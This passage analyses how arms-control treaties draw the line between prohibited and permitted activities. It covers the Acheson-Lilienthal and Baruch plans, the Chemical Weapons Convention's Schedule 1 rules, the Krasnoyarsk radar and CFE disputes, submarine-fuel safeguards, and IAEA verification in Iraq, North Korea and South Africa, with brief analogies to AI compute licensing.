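The 1946 committee had to separate "dangerous" activities, reserved to the agency, from "safe" ones, open to nations under licence. Giving the agency a monopoly over all atomic activities would have made this division unnecessary, but the committee thought countries would find such a monopoly too irksome to keep supporting.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* defines an activity as dangerous if it helps solve any one of three problems in making a bomb: obtaining raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and making these into weapons. An activity is also dangerous if "subtle alterations" to the plant would let it help solve one of these problems. Uranium mining is therefore dangerous, although nobody can make a bomb with a mine alone.

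The committee then combined two tests to exempt some activities. The first was quantity, since a laboratory with a tiny amount of plutonium is no threat. The second was whether the material had been "denatured", meaning mixed with substances that the committee believed would make plutonium or uranium-235 useless for bombs but still usable in reactors. A state could reverse the process, but it would need a complex plant and skilled engineers.

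| What the installation uses or makes | Classification |
|---|---|
| Denatured material, too little for a bomb, and no large output of bomb material | Safe |
| Material that is either denatured or small in amount | Possibly safe, with some supervision |
| Large amounts of material that is not denatured, or need not be | Dangerous |

On these tests, radioactive tracers and small research reactors were safe. Uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives were dangerous.

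Large power reactors were the difficult case. The committee would have called them safe if they burned denatured fuel, contained no additional uranium or thorium that could turn into new bomb material, and had a minimum of supervision. It estimated that a state that diverted the fuel might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. For these reactors, "safe" meant that the other parties would have a long warning. The agency's own dangerous reactors would make the fuel and generate about as much power in the process, so roughly half of all atomic power would have stayed with the agency.

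Because motive did not matter, many breaches would have been easy to judge, but borderline cases would have been harder. Baruch, for instance, wanted the agency to take over any uranium or thorium plant once it reached "the potential of dangerous use", and a plant's owner could have argued for years about whether the plant had reached that point.

The committee expected the line to move. It wanted the agency to do its own research on explosives so that the agency would be the first to learn of a new danger. Baruch agreed that the line had to be open to revision, but neither text settled who could revise it or by what vote. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also left open how the agency would take back from nations an activity that turned out to be dangerous, which would have mattered a great deal to a country that had built a dozen reactors under licence.

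Denaturing shows why revision matters. Three months after the committee reported, Baruch was warning that the public had overestimated denaturing. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with what it called reactor-grade plutonium, which is relatively rich in the isotope that was supposed to spoil plutonium for use in bombs.

A number is easier to apply than a word like "dangerous". The 1952 treaty's limit of 500 grams of nuclear fuel a year is one example, and a compute threshold for AI training would be another. Numbers go out of date too, so the clause still needs a procedure for changing them.

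### Stocks that already exist

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Baruch offered to stop making them and to dispose of the existing ones "pursuant to the terms of the treaty", but only once an adequate system of control was working and punishments were in place. He proposed that the charter set out the stages of the transition. He did not specify at which stage the United States would dispose of its bombs, or who would decide that the controls were adequate. Other countries might have had to open their mines to the agency while the United States still had its bombs.

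The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a proposal that reversed the sequence. It would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946). That would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check on other countries. Baruch had already argued that nobody would trust a ban without guarantees.

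The two sides also disagreed about punishment. Baruch insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto action against a violator. Delegates privately called this "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*. The Soviet Union had few allies at the United Nations, so without a veto it could expect to lose any vote on its own conduct.

Better drafting might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, may not have believed an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of documents on the Soviet response. Still, a dated schedule for disposing of the American bombs would have made the offer harder to dismiss as a way to preserve the American monopoly.

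The Iran deal was much more exact about existing stocks. Iran had to dilute its excess enriched uranium or sell it abroad in return for natural uranium. It moved surplus centrifuges into a hall at Natanz, where the IAEA monitored them continuously. Iran had also been building a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium for weapons, and it agreed to fill the openings in the reactor vessel with concrete.

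These measures differ in how quickly a party can reverse them. Iran could bring a stored centrifuge back into service once it had stopped cooperating with the inspectors, but it could not reuse a vessel filled with concrete. A drafter should estimate how long each item on an inventory would take to restore. Storage may be enough if restoring the item would take longer than the other parties need to respond.

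### Help to outsiders and rival agreements

A party can get around a prohibition by helping someone else do what it may not do itself. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal required Iran, for 15 years, to get the Joint Commission's approval before working on enrichment with any other country or foreign entity. The rule covered equipment exports as well as joint research, so Iran could not lawfully have moved its programme to a friendly state by selling that state the equipment without approval.

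In Sudan, the two parties promised not to arm, train, harbour or support internal armed groups in any way. The 2004 text made no exception for the twelve months when those groups were waiting to join an army, so a party that fed a militia in its camp was arguably in breach. A better-drafted rule barred both parties from encouraging or permitting former militiamen to defect once they had joined one of the forces. This was meant to stop the armies from bidding for each other's commanders after the deadline.

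Other treaties can also undermine a prohibition. Under Article 8 of the 1949 North Atlantic Treaty, each member declares that none of its existing commitments conflicts with the treaty and promises not to enter into any that would. The general provisions of the Iran deal instead state that it sets no precedent for rights and obligations under the 1968 nuclear treaty, and that Iran is eventually expected to be treated like any other party without nuclear weapons. Iran could therefore have relied on its general claim to a right to enrich uranium once the 15 years were over. That is reasonable for a temporary clause, but a permanent one should specify which treaty prevails if they conflict.

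### The choices and their usual faults

| Choice | Reason for it | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Bar possession | Covers old stocks as well as new production | No reliable count of what each party held at the start |
| Bar production | Factories are easier to find and license than hidden stores | Existing stocks escape |
| Bar an activity | Inspectors need not prove motive | Vague terms such as "enrichment related"; idle plants escape |
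| Allow the activity at one site only | Activity at a second site is a breach in itself | No mapped boundary, or no limit on what happens inside it |
| Bind allied groups and companies | A party cannot use others to evade the ban | The party denies the link, or nobody has a duty to act |
| Draw the line with a general test | Covers methods that nobody has thought of yet | Long disputes over borderline cases |
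| Draw the line with a number | Quick to apply | No procedure for updating it |
| Set dates for disposing of stocks | No party keeps a head start indefinitely | The first step depends on controls being "adequate", with nobody named to decide |
| Bar help to outsiders | A party cannot move its programme abroad | The ban also catches help needed during the transition |
| Bar conflicting agreements | A party cannot cite another treaty as an excuse | The clause does not specify which treaty prevails |

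## Writing the exceptions

Few states would sign a prohibition without exceptions. An army needs small amounts of nerve agent to test its gas masks, for example, and a government that gives up its army still needs armed police. Drafters have to allow for such needs without giving a party a lawful way to keep the prohibited capability.

### Six grounds and five limits

Parties usually ask for an exception on one of six grounds:

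- Other duties: the state has obligations that the framework does not cover, such as the overseas garrisons in the 1952 treaty.
- Internal order: the state needs police, whose vehicles and weapons an army could also use.
- Research: scientists need samples or equipment to study the capability.
- Protection: a state that wants to defend itself against a weapon needs some of it to test masks, detectors and antidotes.
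- Civilian use: the same capability makes something useful, as centrifuges make reactor fuel.
- Existing stock: the state had the item before the treaty and wants to keep it or run it down slowly.

The ground for an exception explains why a party wants it but does not stop the exception from growing. A state can have a real need for police and still buy far more armoured vehicles than its police could use. Five kinds of limit can keep an exception close to what its ground justifies.

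| Limit | What it settles | Weak version | Firmer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the party may use the capability for | "Peaceful purposes" | A short list of named uses |
| Quantity | How much the party may have | An amount that does not "compromise" the framework | One number for holdings and another for each year's additions |
| Place | Where the party may keep or use it | An unmapped "site" | A declared facility, with plans and an equipment list |
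| Time | When the exception starts and ends | Until the party no longer needs it | A date, or an event that everyone can see |
| Reporting | What the others learn, and when | "All necessary information" | Named facts, due on a fixed day |

Inspectors can measure quantity and check place directly. Purpose is harder to verify because much of the evidence is in people's plans. A drafter who relies on purpose alone should expect long arguments. Reporting requirements support the other limits, since a ceiling of 10 kilograms does little for the other parties if nobody has to tell them how much is held.

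### Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons completely. Many of the chemicals have lawful uses, so the convention sorts the riskier ones into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with a high weapons risk and few other uses, including sarin, VX, mustard gas and the toxins ricin and saxitoxin. A state may make these only in certain places and amounts, which brings the rules close to an exclusive-commitment clause. The rules are in Part VI of the convention's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

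A state may produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use a Schedule 1 chemical only if it meets four conditions together:

1. It applies the chemical to research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
2. It strictly limits types and quantities to those that "can be justified" for such purposes.
3. It has no more than 1 tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals for these purposes at any time.
4. It acquires no more than 1 tonne of them in any year, counting production, transfers and withdrawals from chemical weapons stocks.

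Both one-tonne ceilings are necessary. With only the ceiling on holdings, a state could make a tonne, use it up in tests and start again, which would keep the workers at a large plant in constant practice. The annual ceiling prevents this, but on its own it would let a state store a tonne every year and have ten after a decade. Withdrawals from old stocks count toward the annual ceiling, so a state could not set aside several tonnes of its former arsenal and call them research material.

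A tonne is small compared with the roughly 72,000 tonnes of agent that members declared as weapons, but it is far more than a laboratory needs. Below the ceiling, compliance depends on the second condition. A state whose research needs 5 kilograms is in breach if it keeps 500, but to prove it an inspector would have to argue about how much the research needs.

Part VI then limits production by place.

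| Where | Permitted purposes | Ceiling | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single small-scale facility, one per state | All four | The national ceiling of 1 tonne | Yes |
| One other facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Further facilities, in any number | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year at each | Yes |
| Laboratories, in any number | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year at each | No |

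The state itself must approve every facility in the first three rows.

The single small-scale facility also has equipment limits. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously. These rules slow a state down but would not keep it below a tonne. A litre of sarin weighs about 1.1 kilograms, so even if each batch yielded only 100 litres from the full 500, the plant would pass a tonne on the tenth batch. However, an inspector can measure a vessel in minutes, and a state that wanted to produce much faster would have to install plainly illegal equipment.

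Protective work is restricted more tightly than medical work. A university may synthesise 50 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical for cancer research without telling anyone abroad, but a military laboratory may not make even one gram to test masks except at a declared facility. This is sensible because protective work is the closest to weapons work in its methods and staff.

Undeclared production in the lowest tier can add up. A state with fifty laboratories making 99 grams each a year would produce almost 5 kilograms that nobody had to declare. That amount would still count towards the one-tonne national limit, but other members would not receive the figures needed to check the total. A licensing scheme that exempted small AI training runs would have the same problem if a developer could split a large project into many exempt runs.

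There is also a small gap. Paragraph 11 covers production of more than 100 grams and paragraph 12 covers less than 100 grams, so on a literal reading a laboratory that makes exactly 100 grams has no permission. This is unlikely to lead to a legal dispute, but a drafter who copies the structure should write "100 grams or less".

### What each tier has to report

For the single facility, the state sends the convention's Technical Secretariat the precise location, a detailed technical description, diagrams and an inventory of equipment. If the facility already exists when the state joins, the state has 30 days to do this. For a new facility, it must do so at least 180 days before operations begin. It must also give at least 180 days' notice of planned changes.

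For each year, the state must also declare its plans at least 90 days before the year begins and its results no later than 90 days after it ends. For 2027, the deadlines are early October 2026 and the end of March 2028. The inspectors can then compare the results with the plans.

The results must include the amount of each chemical produced, consumed and stored, and the precursors (ingredients) used to make it. They must also include the largest quantity stored at any time during the year. Without that figure, a state could keep three tonnes in June, use most of it by December and report a lawful closing balance.

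Facilities in the 10-kilogram tiers report on the same calendar, but the contents of their reports differ slightly. They have to describe production methods only if the work is for protective purposes, presumably because drug companies have trade secrets.

Inspectors visit all the declared facilities and may monitor them with instruments left on site. Part VI sets no number of visits, and their frequency and intensity depend on the risk that the chemicals, the facility and the work pose. At the single small-scale facility, inspectors check the declared quantities, the one-tonne ceiling and, on the first visit, the vessels. At the other facilities, they must verify that the site makes no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical, that the quantities fit the needs of the declared purpose, and that nobody diverts the product. Each facility needs its own agreement on inspection procedures, and a new facility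 may not start work without one.

To stop a state from moving the chemicals beyond the convention's control, separate rules bar it from producing or keeping them outside the territory of member states. It may transfer them only to another member, for one of the four purposes, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third state. Both states must notify the Secretariat at least 30 days before the transfer.

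The Schedule 1 exception has all of the five limits except a time limit. That omission is reasonable, since the need for medicines and gas masks has no end date.

### A radar in the wrong place

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It also restricted large radars, which such defences need and which take years to build. New early-warning radars had to stand "along the periphery" of a party's territory and face outward. There they could detect an attack but would be poorly placed to direct a defence of the interior. The treaty exempted radars that tracked objects in space, and a press report of the time, *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*, noted that the parties could build an unlimited number of these.

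In July 1983 an American satellite spotted a huge new radar near Krasnoyarsk, about 600 miles inside the Soviet border. American analysts concluded that it had been under construction for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

The Soviet government claimed the exception. As late as July 1988 its chief arms control expert, Viktor Karpov, told reporters that the station was for tracking "space objects", as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported. The Americans replied that neither the type of radar nor its location suited that purpose. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* argued in 1985 that the radar pointed in the ideal direction to fill the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage and was not much use for tracking satellites.

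Soviet officials privately agreed. Katayev (1986), an arms control specialist on the Communist Party's staff, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article 6B because its antenna faced inland. It had to face that way to cover the threat from the north-east.

In public, Moscow tried several ways to avoid unconditionally demolishing the Krasnoyarsk radar. It pointed to a new American radar at Thule in Greenland, outside American territory, in *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*. The United States defended Thule as the modernisation of a station older than the treaty, an argument from existing stock. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze offered to turn Krasnoyarsk into an international space centre, or to dismantle it if both sides promised not to leave the treaty for a period, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.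 Washington insisted on demolition. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that at the end of August 1988 Washington threatened to declare the radar a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to end the treaty. The Soviet government then handed the station to its Academy of Sciences.

An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the radar dispute had become a matter of "face". Purpose limits make this a particular danger, because a government that has lied about a purpose can correct the breach only by admitting the lie.

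In October 1989, more than six years after the satellite pictures, Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that the station was "an open violation of ABM" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, 1989). The newspaper also reported that the leadership had decided to dismantle the station despite complaints that seem to have come from the military.

The exception for space-tracking radars did not limit where they could be built. Early-warning radars had to be on the periphery, so a party could avoid that rule by calling an early-warning radar a space-tracking radar. A list of permitted space-tracking sites would have prevented this. Requiring parties to report each large radar before construction would also have helped, because the dispute would have begun at the design stage, when conceding was easy.

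The same problem later arose in reverse when Russia complained about an American-backed radar at Vardø in northern Norway. The United States and Norway said the radar was there only to track space debris. A Russian defence official was confident that it served missile defence but did not plan to ask for an inspection, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says US Radar Violates ABM Treaty*.

### Army divisions in naval uniform

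In November 1990, 22 states signed the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)*, which capped tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The counting rules in Article III open with "All battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles" and then list exceptions, including one for armoured vehicles held by internal security organisations. None of the exceptions mentions naval infantry or coastal defence.

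By then the Soviet military had moved three army divisions to its naval infantry and coastal defence forces. When the signatories exchanged data, the Soviet figures left out more than 6,000 pieces of equipment. Moscow later conceded some of them but still refused to count almost 5,500, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an official commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The uncounted equipment was in the transferred divisions, the Strategic Rocket Forces (which ran the land-based nuclear missiles) and civil defence units.

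The Soviet Union claimed that Article III did not cover these organisations. Its political argument was that the United States had insisted on keeping naval forces out of the treaty. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that one American official thought the General Staff wanted to remind Washington of this, although Pentagon officials tended to call the claim "plain old chiseling". Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov suggested that a future naval treaty might cover the equipment. The American negotiator, James Woolsey, told him the United States would accept this "over my dead body!", according to a history of the talks hosted by FAS.

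All 21 other signatories rejected the Soviet reading. In February 1991 Secretary of State James Baker announced that President Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. A month later a British minister, Douglas Hogg, told parliament that moving equipment to naval command did not exempt it from the treaty (Hansard 1991). The Soviet Union therefore had a strong reason to compromise, because it stood to lose the whole treaty over about 5,500 items.

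The two sides settled the matter at a conference in Vienna on 14 June 1991. The Soviet government's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) accepted four main obligations:

- The naval infantry and coastal defence forces could keep no more than 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery between them, the totals they had at signature.
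- The Soviet Union would make extra reductions of exactly those numbers, so that its overall holdings stayed within the treaty's caps.
- These forces would be open to challenge inspections, meaning inspections at short notice on another party's demand, and the Soviet Union would report on their equipment separately.
- Unless a text expressly provided otherwise, all land-based equipment in the treaty's categories would count "irrespective of assignment".

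The Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces could have 1,701 armoured personnel carriers outside the caps, on internal security grounds. American experts accepted this partly because they worried about the safety of Soviet nuclear materials if the country became unstable.

Neither side had to give up its interpretation. The drafters invented the phrase "in the Treaty-limited categories", which let them describe the tanks without conceding that the treaty limited them. The other signatories accepted the statement by issuing matching ones, and all of these were legally binding. But they were outside the treaty, so breaking one would not automatically have broken the treaty.

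Some of the reductions were less demanding than the totals suggest. The Soviet Union could reduce 753 armoured vehicles by removing the seats along one side and welding in ammunition racks, which turned them into "look-alikes" that the treaty did not limit. It could also move half of the remaining equipment beyond the Urals and destroy an equal number of items there, leaving "sufficient visible evidence" for satellites but giving nobody a right to inspect on the ground. Half of 933 tanks is 466.5, and the Soviet negotiators agreed to 467 because they considered it absurd to destroy half a tank.

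The exception lacked a limit on quantity. On the Soviet reading, a naval unit could have any number of tanks, so the army could avoid scrapping a tank by transferring it. The June statement removed this incentive by counting extra naval tanks against the national cap. The fourth obligation went further and ruled out the same argument for any other organisation. Civil defence units had no express exception, so their equipment counted too.

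### Fuel for submarines

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, the IAEA's checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material to a bomb. The IAEA's standard agreement applies safeguards to material "in all peaceful nuclear activities". Paragraph 14 covers military uses other than weapons, such as submarine reactors, under the heading "Non-application of safeguards to nuclear material to be used in non-peaceful activities".

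A state that wants to use the paragraph must tell the agency and promise not to put the material into weapons while safeguards do not apply. The two then specify, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material, and safeguards resume once the material returns to peaceful use. The agency does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

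The paragraph dates from negotiations in the early 1970s. According to InDepthNews, the same countries that had got the treaty's safeguards limited to peaceful activities also pressed for this paragraph. Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report* noted in November 2026 that nobody had completed an arrangement under it.

Australia may be among the first states to use such an exception. Under AUKUS, a 2021 pact, Britain and the United States are helping it replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones. British and American naval reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. China argues that transferring such material to a state without nuclear weapons is a matter for all IAEA members, and has repeatedly put the issue on the agenda of the agency's Board of Governors.

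The three partners replied in FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), a speech published by the British foreign ministry. They argued that the drafters of the 1968 treaty had foreseen naval propulsion, and that the treaty permits transfers of nuclear material at any enrichment level if these are not for weapons and respect the relevant safeguards. They have the better case on the wording, because paragraph 14 plainly provides for a military use other than weapons.

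On the merits of the exception, *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (Rauf, 2026) argues that the Australian, Brazilian and South Korean programmes will exploit critical weaknesses in the treaty and its safeguards. It estimates that several thousand kilograms of uranium are involved, some of it enriched to 93% or more. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. One tonne of uranium enriched to 93% contains about 37 times that amount.

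The Australian talks were continuing in June 2026. *Agenda item 11* (2026), from Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, listed the questions still under discussion, including how to define the facility and the area within which inspectors will account for the material. By then the IAEA had visited relevant locations and taken environmental samples. Australia promises that the agency will be able to confirm at every stage of a submarine's life that nobody has diverted material. Inspectors cannot visit a submarine on patrol, so the promise depends heavily on an arrangement that does not yet exist.

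Brazil is using a different text, Article 13 of its joint safeguards agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and ABACC, the two countries' own inspection agency. Article 13 provides for "Special Procedures" for nuclear material in submarine propulsion, whereas the standard paragraph provides for not applying safeguards at all. Brazil opened talks in December 2021, according to IAEA (2024). In November 2025, Japan welcomed faster progress in the talks and the agency's regular checks on the design of the facilities (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, 2025). At the 2026 review conference of the 1968 treaty, the Brazilian government said that its submarine would use low-enriched uranium and posed no proliferation risk.

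Neither party to those talks is under much pressure to finish. Brazil has put back the *Álvaro Alberto*, which would be its first submarine with a reactor, by 13 years to 2038, and its navy wants another $194 million a year, according to Petrov's *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (2026).

South Korea began its own consultations in October 2026. It plans to make fuel from imported uranium enriched to 20% or less. A South Korean official told the Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would not supply the material if the talks with the IAEA went badly, so for now Washington's control over the supply imposes some of the restraint missing from the text.

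Paragraph 14 has a purpose limit, a reporting duty and a loose time limit. It has no ceiling on quantity or enrichment, so a state could lawfully remove enough uranium for a hundred bombs from safeguards if it had enough submarines to justify the amount. The time limit is also weaker than it looks, because the core of a modern American or British submarine lasts as long as the boat, about three decades. A limit on location would make little sense for a submarine at sea, though it could apply to fuel in storage or in a factory. The obvious fix is to set a ceiling in kilograms for each boat and a maximum enrichment of 20%. Brazil and South Korea could accept the enrichment limit without changing their plans, but Australia could not.

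The text also doesn't make clear who decides. At the IAEA Board meeting in November 2026, China's ambassador, Li Song, demanded that the Board and all member states decide how to monitor South Korea's fuel. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reported the State Department's reply that the IAEA already had authority to negotiate. Both Washington's allies and the IAEA expect a finished arrangement to go to the Board for "appropriate action", which could mean a vote that might block it or only a chance to take note of it.

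### A closed list or a general purpose test

A drafter can write a closed list of exceptions or allow any use that meets a general description. The Chemical Weapons Convention does both. The definition reproduced by NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, allows toxic chemicals in general to be used for industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical "or other peaceful purposes", as well as for protection and military purposes unrelated to chemical weapons. The convention allows Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, for only four purposes, so a factory may not use them as industrial ingredients even to make a peaceful product.

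A closed list can shorten arguments. Under the June 1991 statement, a Soviet civil defence unit's armoured vehicles counted because the unit was not on the list, so nobody had to decide why it had them. The status of the Krasnoyarsk radar, by contrast, depended on its purpose. The Americans disputed that purpose for six years, even though they had photographs of the radar and knew its location and the direction it faced.

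A closed list also restricts harmless uses. Medical laboratories use minute amounts of saxitoxin for diagnosis, but the original rules required 30 days' notice before even these amounts could cross a border. The parties had to add paragraph 5bis to allow notice on the day of transfer for medical shipments of 5 milligrams or less.

Lists can also go out of date by leaving out items they should cover. Members first amended the convention's chemical schedules in 2019, 22 years after it took effect, when they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, according to the *Declarations Handbook* (2022) of the OPCW, the organisation that runs the convention. They acted after someone used a Novichok nerve agent, a type missing from the list, in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. Novichok weapons were already illegal because the purpose test covers any toxic chemical,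 but small-scale production of these agents was not subject to the Schedule 1 ceilings, declarations and inspections. Once members changed the list, the existing duties in Part VI applied to the new entries without further drafting, as OPCW (2020) explained.

The general test of purpose works best in the prohibition itself, where it covers things that nobody has invented yet. It is much weaker as an exception, because the party that wants to keep the capability also knows most about its own purposes. For a capability with few lawful uses, the drafter should list every permitted use and set a numerical limit for each. For something in daily use across an economy, such as chlorine, a complete list would be unworkable, and a purpose test with reporting above a set quantity is more realistic.

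A closed list needs a quick way to change it, preferably one that does not require every party to ratify an amendment. The June 1991 statement set exact limits on Soviet forces, including tanks, but had no amendment procedure and no end date. By the end of that year the Soviet Union had broken up, and its successor states had to work out among themselves who owned the tanks.

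## Verifying that nothing exists outside the framework

If a state declares 40 kilograms of nerve agent at a Schedule 1 facility, an inspector can weigh it. Checking for an undeclared second laboratory is much harder, because inspectors don't know where to look.

Checking that a state has declared everything it should is the problem of completeness. It is harder than checking correctness, which is whether what the state did declare is true. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from an American government laboratory, former IAEA inspectors describe how they coined the phrase "correctness and completeness". They were in the office of Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, debating whether correctness already implied completeness, and decided that it did not.

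The IAEA can verify that a country's declared nuclear material remains in peaceful use without establishing that the declaration is complete. It reached that conclusion about Iran's declared material for 2006, but made no progress on the open questions about whether Iran's declaration was complete, according to a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

An exclusive-commitment clause depends mostly on confirming that no party keeps the capability outside the framework. Under a cap of 700 missiles, one hidden extra missile changes little, but where the clause allows none outside the framework, a hidden missile may give its owner something that no other party has. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because cheating would shift the balance of power further.

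### Iraq: a hidden programme at an inspected site

Iraq had joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA safeguards. Its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, had hundreds of buildings, but before 1991 inspectors could enter only four locations there. After an Israeli air raid in 1981, Iraq surrounded the site with an earth bank at least 30 metres high, which also hid much of it from visitors.

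Inspectors came twice a year, in April and November, so Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for other work between visits. According to the IAEA record of a 1991 meeting, an Australian delegate said that Iraq had secretly produced and separated plutonium in safeguarded facilities.

The agency did not use its full legal powers. The negotiators of the standard safeguards agreement had rejected a proposal to confine inspections to material that the state reported, but for twenty years the agency concentrated on declared material, one facility at a time. A former inspector told PNNL that governments in general had assumed a country that signed the 1968 treaty would keep its promise.

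After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687 in April 1991, which let inspectors go anywhere at any time, see any document and question anyone. A 35-member IAEA team reached Iraq in May. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, the team photographed a large complex that Iraqi officials called a chemical plant. A veteran of the wartime American bomb project later examined the photographs and said that Iraq had meant to enrich uranium to about 5% in the larger halls and further in the smaller ones, as the Americans had done at Oak Ridge.

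During the second inspection, Iraqi soldiers fired on inspectors who were photographing a lorry carrying a huge circular magnet. Such magnets bend streams of uranium ions so that the lighter uranium-235 separates from the rest. The IAEA team concluded that Iraq had been running an undeclared programme to enrich uranium using such magnets, and Iraq admitted it at the third inspection.

Iraq built the magnet programme almost entirely by itself, so the programme left few traces abroad. Its separate centrifuge programme relied on foreign purchases and was visible in open sources by the late 1980s, though nobody pressed the agency to investigate. Export records can therefore reveal some programmes but miss those that buy little abroad.

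The inspectors needed intelligence as well as access to expose Iraq's weapons work. A source inside Iraq revealed where officials had moved the most damaging papers, and a government passed the tip to the agency in time. On the sixth inspection, the team found a document proving that Iraq was trying to design a bomb. A long standoff in a car park followed because the team refused to leave without the papers.

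Even with these powers, the work took years. Iraq's first declaration was a single page denying that it had a nuclear programme, and the version the agency finally accepted was several thousand pages long. Foreign centrifuge experts spent two years trying to understand one design before Iraq produced the man who had worked on it, and he explained it in five minutes. By December 1998 the IAEA had no key nuclear disarmament issues outstanding, but some uncertainty about completeness remained, according to a summary on the Acronym Institute site.

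### North Korea: samples that did not match

In May 1992 North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in one operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces in the plant for traces. Americium builds up in plutonium after separation, so its proportion shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The results suggested several operations in different years, and the plutonium did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same operation.

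The samples showed that the declaration was incomplete, but not whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. To find out, the agency wanted to test waste at two undeclared sites it had identified from American satellite images. Satellites are one of a state's national technical means, its own tools for watching others. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military.

In February 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors called access "essential and urgent". It relied on a provision for special inspections, which lets the agency seek access to places it does not routinely inspect. North Korea still refused and announced in March that it would leave the 1968 treaty. On 1 April the Board reported North Korea to the Security Council.

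The IAEA had a legal basis and physical evidence for an inspection, but North Korea still refused it access. The agency could refer the case without proving that North Korea had hidden plutonium. Under the safeguards agreement, it was enough that the agency could not verify that nobody had diverted material. Drafters should copy this rule, because if a referral requires proof of a hidden site, a party can block it by refusing inspectors access.

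### The Additional Protocol

In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the agency could check whether states' declarations were complete. In May 1997 it approved better tools for doing so in the Model Additional Protocol, which states could add to their safeguards agreements. The protocol made four main changes.

- States report more, including uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and exports of listed equipment.
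- They describe every building on a nuclear site, and inspectors already there can normally ask to enter any of them at two hours' notice. At Tuwaitha this would have covered the hundreds of buildings that inspectors never saw.
- Inspectors can visit other places at 24 hours' notice, for defined reasons such as resolving an inconsistency, and take environmental samples.
- The state can arrange "managed access", for example by covering equipment, to protect commercial secrets or sensitive designs.

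A former inspector told PNNL that the protocol falls far short of the powers inspectors had in Iraq, and that the phrase "anytime, anywhere" access, which press reports sometimes use, is misleading. He doubted that any state would accept the Iraq powers unless forced to. The protocol is also voluntary. Iran applied it provisionally from January 2016 and stopped in February 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*.

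Where a state has both agreements in force, the agency can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material has remained in peaceful activities. This means that inspectors looked for signs of undeclared work and found none. As of the end of 2020, the agency had drawn this conclusion for 72 countries. Blix told the Board that no safeguards system could give absolute assurance.

### South Africa: reconstructing a dismantled programme

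According to SIPRI (2023), an account by a participant in the inspections, South Africa built nuclear weapons in the 1980s and had secretly dismantled its seven devices by 1991. It then signed a safeguards agreement and declared its nuclear material without mentioning the weapons. IAEA members asked the agency to verify that the inventory was complete.

The inspectors calculated how much highly enriched uranium the plants could have produced and compared it with the amount declared. The operators had kept 15 years of detailed records, apparently against their own rules. The team recreated the whole production history with hand calculators. Laboratories in several countries dated samples of the paper and ink to rule out forgery. Rich Hooper, who led the calculations, told PNNL that he had never doubted the records, because the clerks' personal quirks would have been very hard to fake.

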